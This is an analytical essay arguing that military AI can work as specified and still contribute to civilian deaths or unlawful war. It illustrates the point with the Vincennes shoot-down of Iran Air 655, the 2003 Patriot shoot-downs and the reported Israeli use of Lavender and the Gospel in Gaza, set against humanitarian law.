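# Military AI that works as intended: civilian deaths and breaches of international law

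## Technical safety, harmful use and the law of war

A military AI system can work exactly as its makers specified and still help to kill civilians, or be used in a war that breaks international law. People choose the targets, the number of civilian deaths they will accept, the pace of attack and the purpose of the operation, and a reliable system will carry out those choices even when they are bad. Better engineering can prevent harm caused by the system's errors and by some of its operators' errors, but it does not change those choices.

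Armed forces use artificial intelligence to manage supplies, run war games, search satellite pictures and intercepted messages, and draw up lists of possible targets. The last use causes the most concern, and discussion of it conflates technical safety with harm of use. Technical safety means that a system does what its specification requires, reliably and securely, without unintended behaviour, and that its operators can control it. Harm of use comes from the purpose, settings or circumstances in which people use a system, whether or not anything malfunctions. If software confuses two addresses and a bomb destroys the wrong house, technical safety has failed. If the bomb destroys the intended house and the planners knew that a family was asleep inside, the result is harm of use, and no test of the software would have found a fault.

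### The narrow and the broad sense of safety

Engineers use "safe" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a component is safe if it meets its specification. For example, the software recognises tanks at the promised rate, keeps intruders out and stops when the operator tells it to. Reliability is a large part of this. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, define a reliable system as one that will function as intended for a given time in a given environment. Most of what a developer can measure is safety in the narrow sense. Benchmark scores for accuracy, robustness, fairness or even "alignment" describe a component, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out, so a laboratory can test for these properties.

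In the broad sense, safety is a property of a whole system of machines, people and procedures. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for this sense for decades. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and leaves it to the system's stakeholders to identify those losses. Her standard illustration is a reliable gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, but unsafe to fire in a crowded mall, even though it is just as reliable there.

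In her column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she writes that virtually every accident involving software began in the requirements, the statement of what the software should do. She has seen hundreds of such accidents and knows of none in which the requirements were correct, complete and safe but programmers implemented them wrongly. One engineer's cases are not a random sample, but whatever the true proportion is, a test compares software with its requirements, so a dangerous requirement passes the test. Suppose an air force orders a program that lists every target for which it forecasts ten civilian deaths or fewer. Testers can check the forecasts, but they cannot find out by testing whether ten is an acceptable number.

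*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It is not sufficient because a malicious owner can use an accurate face-recognition system to pick out the people they want to marginalise. It is not necessary because other safeguards can make up for errors. Aviation weather models make wrong predictions, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Similarly, in war, an error-prone targeting program does less damage where trained staff have the time and authority to reject its suggestions.

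Part of the dispute over whether a given military system is safe is therefore about what "safe" means. Suppose a system finds people accurately, never crashes, obeys its operators and is used in a campaign of unlawful attacks. A supplier who calls it safe and a critic who calls it unsafe may agree about every fact. The system is safe in the narrow sense, but unsafe in the broad sense if civilian deaths count as unacceptable losses. Once both have said which sense they mean, they are left with a practical dispute over who must examine the system's purpose and settings, and what power that person has to stop its use.

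The proviso about dead civilians matters because an air force that listed only its own crews and aircraft as possible losses could follow Leveson's method carefully and still call a campaign that killed thousands of civilians safe. Her *Safety-III* is mainly about hospitals, where patients are plainly stakeholders. In an air campaign, the people most exposed to harm often live on the enemy's territory, and nobody consults them. Official definitions don't solve this problem. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, and NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces that definition. Read literally, it would rule out every working weapon. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. This excludes deliberate killings,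 and it is at least unclear whether it covers the deaths of civilians whom planners did not target but expected to die. The broad sense of safety therefore needs a list of losses from another source, and in armed conflict the obvious source is the law.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The categories of harm used by writers on AI policy also fit poorly when an army uses a product that works. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the prevailing division at the time, between accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk is the risk of harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, as with faked video for political disruption.

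Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that this pair of headings directs attention to the last step before the harm and hides the longer chain of causes behind it. Their example is a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third heading, structural risk, for risks that arise from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. They also cited the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables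 forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the war, although the railways ran as their builders intended.

Suppose a defence ministry buys a targeting program, uses it to find targets as the contract foresees, and kills many civilians. The deaths do not count as an accident, because the program behaved as intended. Misuse is a closer fit, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition requires only unethical use, not malice, but the word suggests use against a product's purpose, and this program's purpose was to find targets. The usual remedies for misuse are to keep the tool away from malicious people and to punish those who abuse it. Both require an authority above the user, but here the user is a government, and often the same one that would have to write the restrictions. The parties also usually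 disagree about whether the use was wrong.

The structural heading covers part of the case. If rival armies adopt faster targeting because each fears falling behind, the pressure on any one commander has structural causes. But the structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk, whereas a commander who lowers the number of civilian deaths he will accept can change the result the same day. Negligence is also hard to classify. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, places negligent harms between accident and misuse, and an officer who approves a strike without looking at the evidence seems to belong there. It is probably best to treat the headings as overlapping, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* does, and to use them to find causes rather than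 to file each case under one heading.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by 96 experts, has the same gap. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dobbe's summary lists the malicious uses as fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks, but not the use of AI by armed forces to choose targets. The report's glossary is broader. It defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, and its examples include use for nefarious purposes as well as costly malfunctions.

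### How a target passes from intelligence to strike

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Landmines, for example, sometimes count as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information, or proposes targets, for people who then decide. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of such software: describing, by filtering data and flagging what matters; predicting, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommending a target or a course of action.

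Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, regards the step from providing information to proposing actions as the important one. He contrasts TITAN, a ground system that collects and displays battlefield data, with Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril that aims to have language models draft operational plans. He writes that the first kind of tool "sharpens situational awareness" and the second "reshapes the decision space". A commander who gets a short list of options may never consider one that is missing from it.

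The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is clear in theory but less so in use. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the same hardware engages it without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon.

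Both kinds of system work inside the targeting process, the steps from intelligence through identification, review and approval to the strike and its assessment. The military also calls it the kill chain. Doctrines divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals of the effort.
2. Staff identify targets, build target lists and choose the means of attack.
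3. Forces find the person or object and attack.
4. Analysts assess the effect.

In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. An autonomous weapon acts only in the third phase, while decision-support software can be used in all four. Blanchard and Bruun judge, however, that using such software to set the overall goals is still more an aspiration than a reality.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, which records civilian harm, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, follows an invented case through these steps. An army is watching a disused community centre in a neighbouring country. A phone enters the area and sends a text message. Software translates part of the message as "launching soon", and no translator is on duty. Another program links the phone to a 30-year-old man. It uses his contacts, posts and movements to score his likelihood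 of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the threshold at which the system classifies him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score, and the command sends a drone.

Airwars wrote the story to warn of errors in the tools, and fiction cannot establish how often such things happen. But the story also shows that people set the threshold at seven and decided that three minutes were enough. Those decisions would remain even if none of the programs ever mistranslated or confused two people.

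Time pressure matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias together can reduce the operator to a passive approver, so that a decision-support system works in practice as an autonomous weapon. They also note that some of the danger comes from design choices rather than faults. These tools are meant to simplify the operator's view of the battlefield, so the operator does not see what the designers chose to filter out.

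### The law on fighting and the law on going to war

Two bodies of international law apply. The law on resort to force governs whether a state may use force, and international humanitarian law governs how the parties fight, whatever the reason for the war.

Three rules of humanitarian law matter most for targeting, and their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances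 of the time. Proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions, in Article 57, require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm excessive.

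The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but the core of the three rules binds them as customary law, which arises from the practice of states that consider themselves legally bound. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress that commanders remain responsible for validating targets and weighing civilian harm whatever technology they use. They also argue that a targeting program could in principle pass a weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon before its use, and still contribute to unlawful harm because of how a force uses it.

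Under this wording, a civilian death is not by itself a breach of humanitarian law. The proportionality test depends on what the attacker could expect before the attack, and it permits some civilian deaths if the military advantage is large enough. There is no agreed number for what counts as "excessive". A breach also need not kill a civilian. Gunners who shell a market and miss have broken the law, and so has a commander who bombs a house without making a feasible check, even if only soldiers turn out to be inside. Harm of use is therefore a wider idea than illegality, and a system can contribute to many deaths that no court would call unlawful.

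The law on resort to force rests on Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter recognises two exceptions, which are self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51 of the Charter (a different provision from Article 51 of the protocol), and action authorised by the Security Council. A state may also invite foreign forces onto its own territory. States and lawyers have long disagreed about whether self-defence extends to attacks that have not yet begun.

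The law on when a state may use force operates independently of the law on how it must fight. An aggressor's pilots can obey every rule on targeting, and a country that defends itself lawfully can still break those rules by attacking civilians. Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers who keep the rules in an unjust war still do moral wrong. Better AI target recognition may help a force distinguish civilians from combatants, as the law requires, but it has no bearing on whether the state had a right to attack.

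### The number of strikes and the deaths per strike

Supporters of military AI argue that it will make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths. Critics such as Blanchard and Bruun reply that faster decisions allow more attacks in quick succession, which exposes civilians to more of them. The two claims are compatible, because they concern different factors in one identity:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

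Software that reduces civilian deaths per strike can still increase total deaths if it leads to more strikes. In a hypothetical example, an air force carries out 100 strikes a month, which kill an average of two civilians each, or 200 in total. It then adopts software that halves the deaths per strike and lets staff process three times as many targets. The air force now carries out 300 strikes a month and kills 300 civilians, 50% more than before. Total deaths would have fallen only if the number of strikes had less than doubled.

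On the usual reading, proportionality applies to each attack and not to the campaign as a whole, so all 300 strikes might be lawful despite the increase.

The identity does not establish what caused a change in either factor. The extra strikes might have happened without the software. They might also have replaced artillery fire that would have killed more people, or shortened the war. Deaths per strike depend on the system's accuracy and on the civilian-death limit, the number of expected civilian deaths that commanders allow for a given kind of target. If commanders raise the limit while the software improves, deaths per strike can still rise.

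Judging any particular case therefore requires asking both whether the system did what it was specified to do and whether a better system, with the same people giving the same orders, would have prevented the harm. Both questions are necessary because software may perfectly meet a poor specification.

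## Iran Air Flight 655: accurate data and a downed airliner

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's computers had the correct altitude and transponder code for the airliner from take-off until the missiles hit. The captain, Will Rogers, fired because his crew had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards his ship.

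Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The US military's own inquiry rejected the charge. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) concluded that the crew sincerely believed the aircraft was hostile and that the ship's combat system, Aegis, "functioned as designed". Fogarty was a rear admiral on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for US forces in the Gulf. His team had tapes of the ship's radar and computer data, which they could compare with the crew's reports almost second by second.

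### The seven minutes

Aegis combines a long-range radar, computers that follow many contacts at once, and missile launchers. The ship also carried equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in a format called Mode III. A second format, Mode II, is military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for it.

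The crew had reasons to expect an attack. American warships were escorting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the USS Stark by mistake, and the United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders need not wait to be shot at. Intelligence warned of an Iranian operation around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired on its helicopter. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

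The table shows the altitudes recorded on the tapes alongside what the crew did and reported, as Fogarty reconstructed them. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship. The airliner's transponder sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout the flight.

| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude on the tapes | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, taking off | An operator labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
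| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Several operators had the contact's data on their consoles |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters that it would fire on the F-14 at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers held his fire at 20 miles; some of the crew later recalled a descent beginning about then |
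| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Shortly before the end of this minute, reports of falling altitude began |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile left 17 seconds later |

The missiles hit at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. The airliner was still climbing and still inside its assigned airway.

### How the crew came to report a descending F-14

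The ship's equipment did show a Mode II code, but Fogarty concluded that it came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. His transponder indicator picked up signals only from within a "gate", a limited area that he had to move by hand, and he did not move it for almost 90 seconds. The gate still covered the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship. Any military aircraft parked there could have sent the code, because the weather that morning allowed radio signals to travel unusually far. The main computer never attached the military code to Flight 655.

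After the supervisor announced an F-14, another operator tagged the aircraft as one on the large screen in front of the senior officers. When an officer suggested it was a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, but the tag stayed. The crew also treated the lack of reply to their radio warnings as a sign of hostility. Fogarty judged the warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. He also thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

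The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the other stations informed, called out that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end. The readout on his own console would have shown a steady climb. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He told the inquiry that data meant nothing to him at that moment because "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable. Between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, 20 to 30 seconds passed.

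Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfillment": a person sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new evidence to fit it. On this account, the coordinator was certain that an F-14 was attacking and expected it to descend. The diagnosis fits the facts, but the two specialists made it after the hearings had closed, and nobody could test it. Fogarty also offered simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have called out only distances, which were falling, and his listeners may have heard them as altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. One supervisor's recollection added to the confusion by giving an altitude of 7,800 feet, which, according to the tapes, was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the hit.

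The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes more of the mistake to the computers. The Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had numbered it 4131. The computers matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. They then gave 4474 to an American jet far away over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

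Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. At 06:51 a British destroyer sent the track number 4474 over the shared data link for a friendly aircraft 100 to 120 miles away. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up that contact for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 385. However, Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, and the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked at it, well above the 7,800 feet in the ship's report. The number probably explains some of the confusion, but it can't explain the shouted reports from a man who had noticed the change to 4131 himself.

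Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially repeated the crew's version of events to the public, saying that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statement with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted it on all three points.

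### Whether the displays were safe

When Fogarty's conclusions leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed. There is good evidence that the radar was accurate. The tapes were complete apart from a fraction of one non-critical tape, and the crew of the Sides independently saw the same code and the same climb.

The finding is weaker for the displays. Investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not establish what Rogers, his air-defence adviser and the ship's tactical action officer did at their consoles. The technical team also came from the Navy's Aegis organisations, which had an interest in the result. The evidence therefore strongly supports "functioned as designed" for the sensors and the main computer, but that finding does not settle whether the design gave the officers what they needed.

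Critics of the displays can cite the Navy's own description of them. The senior officers sat before four large screens that showed each contact's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare successive numbers on a small text readout. The screen also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, although it was well inside the airway. The transponder indicator could also be picking up signals from one place while the operator was watching an aircraft somewhere else.

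None of this was a malfunction, but in the broad sense of safety, a system is unsafe if it contains information that could save an airliner and the person with the firing key is unlikely to see it. Crowe maintained that Aegis had performed as designed, but he came close to conceding this point when he recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, with vital data on the large screen and a way to mark a contact as ascending or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screen and to make the transponder gate follow the selected aircraft.

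Defenders of the system reply that the altitude was available and that trained people should have read it. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's console would have exposed the error. The frigate Sides had no Aegis system, yet its captain judged the aircraft harmless, and two of his crew took it for a pilgrim flight. This shows that people could read the situation correctly with simpler equipment, though the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the frigate was not in a gunfight.

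The way Rogers had organised his crew also had faults. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and given that officer the extra job of talking to headquarters by radio. This left the ship's air-warfare coordination to a man who had not finished qualifying for the post. The tapes show the replacement repeatedly pressing buttons out of order as he tried to assign a weapon. Crist thought the change removed a second check on the reports. Operators who did not belong on the internal voice circuit had also joined it and overloaded it.

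These explanations are compatible, since either better displays or a crew that checked every important report might have prevented the mistake. The choice between them matters mainly for deciding how to prevent similar mistakes. Training crews to check the altitude seems a poor substitute for displaying it in front of them, because people are most likely to skip a check when they are under stress.

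Even then the airliner might not have survived. Crowe argued that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked from nine miles away, and that the report of a descent was probably not decisive. Crist thought the report "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. The reviewers had the same tapes but disagreed about what Rogers was thinking, which the tapes could not show.

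Some causes originated above the ship's level of command. Headquarters had instructed its ships to label every contact from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction after the shoot-down. Fogarty listed ten scheduled civil departures from Bandar Abbas for that Sunday alone, and each would have started with that label under the instruction. He also noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean. In the narrow Gulf, its weapons could "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser there as the best defence against Iran's shore-based missiles. He may well have been right, but the decision also put a fast, long-range weapon beside a civil airway.

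### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot missile system itself misidentified two aircraft as missiles. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

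An officer on the Vincennes who doubted what the crew were shouting could have checked the screen, which showed accurate data. Aegis had no function for recognising types of aircraft, so the F-14 label came from the crew. Patriot did sort aircraft from missiles, and when it made a mistake, an operator who checked the screen saw the wrong classification. That is a technical failure, and the remedy starts with the classification.

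People still contributed to the British case. The inquiry found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so the software may have worked as programmed. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Correcting the classification would have prevented the false alarm in 2003, whereas the main computer on the Vincennes produced no false output to correct.

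### Automation and machine learning

Aegis tracked contacts and guided missiles using rules that engineers had written, not machine learning. The Vincennes shootdown is therefore no evidence of how often a classifier trained on examples makes mistakes. Such a classifier might have recognised the airliner and prevented the disaster, or it might have failed as Patriot did.

A correct figure can fail to reach the person who decides, however the computer produced it. The crew of the Vincennes trusted the software too little, relying on a voice on a headset instead of the data. The captain of the Sides made the opposite mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had a better picture than he did, so he never passed on his correct judgement that the aircraft was an airliner. Accurate software does not prevent either mistake. A navy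 can at least record what each decision-maker's screen displays, so that a future inquiry does not have to guess what the captain could see.

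## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: permitted civilian deaths and the number of targets

The crew of the Vincennes did not know they were firing at an airliner. Israeli intelligence officers told reporters that in Gaza, the army estimated before an air strike how many civilians it would kill, and approved strikes up to a set number of civilian deaths. The officers also described software that proposed targets faster than staff could examine them. The Israeli military denies much of this account.

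The war began after Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Much of what the public knows about the software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. Neither article names its intelligence sources.

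### What the three systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines intelligence from many sources to recommend buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied armed group. The military acknowledges the system, and its spokesman said in November 2023 that the military used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

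According to the officers, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that he or she belongs to the military wing of either group. The developers trained it on data about known operatives to find people with similar features. The commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, described such a "target machine" in a book published under a pen name. His examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not mention Lavender, but its examples show a problem with the method, because people fleeing a war also change phones and addresses.

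The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the technique positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their research on Lavender. The developers have examples of people they believe to be militants and a large population about whom they know little, but no list of confirmed civilians. Software trained this way can rank people by their resemblance to the examples, but someone must still choose the score above which a person counts as a target.

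The third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks marked men and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family home. The officers said the army usually attacked there, at night, because a man was easiest to find at home. All three tools are decision-support systems, because none of them fires a weapon.

### The officers' account of approval

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army attacked people at home with civilians nearby only if they were senior commanders, and staff gathered evidence on each one individually. After 7 October it allowed such attacks on any member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them junior.

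About two weeks into the war, analysts checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised Lavender's widespread use. The officers said that from then on, nobody had to examine the underlying intelligence on a junior target. One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each, long enough to confirm that the target was a man. The army assumed that a marked woman was a mistake, because the armed wings have no women.

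Two officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. They said it several times approved strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. Another source put the expected civilian deaths at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. B. said the limit for junior targets fell from 15 to five after the first week, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", and later rose again.

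The 90% figure is the share of marked people whom analysts judged to be affiliated with Hamas, and "affiliated" was loosely defined. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers. The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the analysts drew the sample. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence staff. A lower threshold normally marks more people wrongly, so the error rate among the 37,000 people marked, which B. described as the peak number, may well have exceeded 10%. But nobody has published an error rate for human analysts doing the same work under the same pressure, so it is unclear whether Lavender made more mistakes than the people it replaced.

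### The military's account of human review

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the military's full statement. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. According to the statement, military directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

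The statement also rejected the claim about fixed limits. It said that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It also said that staff consider the building, its surroundings and nearby civilians when choosing bombs. According to the statement, most of the munitions are precision-guided, and the aircraft's systems calculate the release point for unguided bombs. The military blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine partly agreed, but said that no military activity took place in the homes where the army routinely bombed suspected militants.

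The military published a further explanation in June 2024. As Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises it, the Gospel directs analysts towards objects that may be connected to armed groups. The analysts then investigate for themselves, and an authorised officer must approve the result. The military said its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

One part of the denial, that the military does not use software to predict who is a militant, is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said the year before. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that +972 Magazine obtained. He stressed that people make the final decisions. He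 may have meant a tool other than Lavender, but he was plainly describing software of this kind. The claims about human review are harder to check, because officers under pressure may not carry out the careful examination that a directive requires.

### What later reporting and research added

The best independent evidence concerns the civilian-death limits. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times report, describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be harmed. For other strikes, the limit was sometimes five civilians and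 rarely ten or more.

The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed military records, and verified the orders with officers who knew their content. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that its methods were lawful. It later tightened the rules, and from 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.

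Outside counts show the effect of the order. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

Kingsley partly supports each side's account of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, which is closer to the military's description than to a scoring machine. But three officers said that in some units a man's presence in Lavender was enough to confirm him as a militant, while in other units officers wanted to overhear him speaking about his role in Hamas. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The 20-second check was therefore probably used by some units, not the whole army.

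In September 2026 the directors Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They had interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The film adds witnesses, but it is not wholly independent confirmation because it builds on earlier reporting by +972, Local Call and the Guardian (ETV Bharat, *Oscar-Winning Israeli Filmmakers' Documentary On Gaza War Premieres At Venice Film Festival*, 2026). The directors had already published some of the testimony in those outlets (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation*, 2026).

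Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* reports that the military's spokesman, Effie Defrin, called the film's allegations false and distorted. He was responding to the promotional material, and he asked the directors to let the military watch the whole film so that it could answer each allegation. The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel".

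Lawyers and human rights researchers have mostly assessed these accounts and published documents rather than the systems themselves. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that they put Israeli forces at risk of violating the rule of distinction. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using such software leads to systematic violations. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also starts from reports that the military used AI to identify individuals. If the reports are wrong about how officers used Lavender, the legal conclusions lose much of their support. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the same reservation. Outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems, although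 RUSI thinks the available evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy.

### Why better accuracy leaves the limit in place

Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 men and is right about 90% of them, so that 100 are not militants. Suppose also that the army attacks each man once, at home, under a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike. The rule then permits up to

1,000 strikes × 15 civilian deaths = 15,000 civilian deaths

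The figure of 15,000 is an upper limit, because many homes would hold fewer than 15 other people and some of the strikes would never take place. It excludes the 100 wrongly marked men, because the planners count them as fighters.

If the software made no errors, all 1,000 marked men would be militants, but the ceiling would still be 15,000. If the army instead removed the 100 misidentified civilians from the list and did not replace them, the ceiling would fall only to 13,500. Lowering the limit to five would reduce the ceiling to 5,000, even with the flawed software. By B.'s account, commanders did this for a time.

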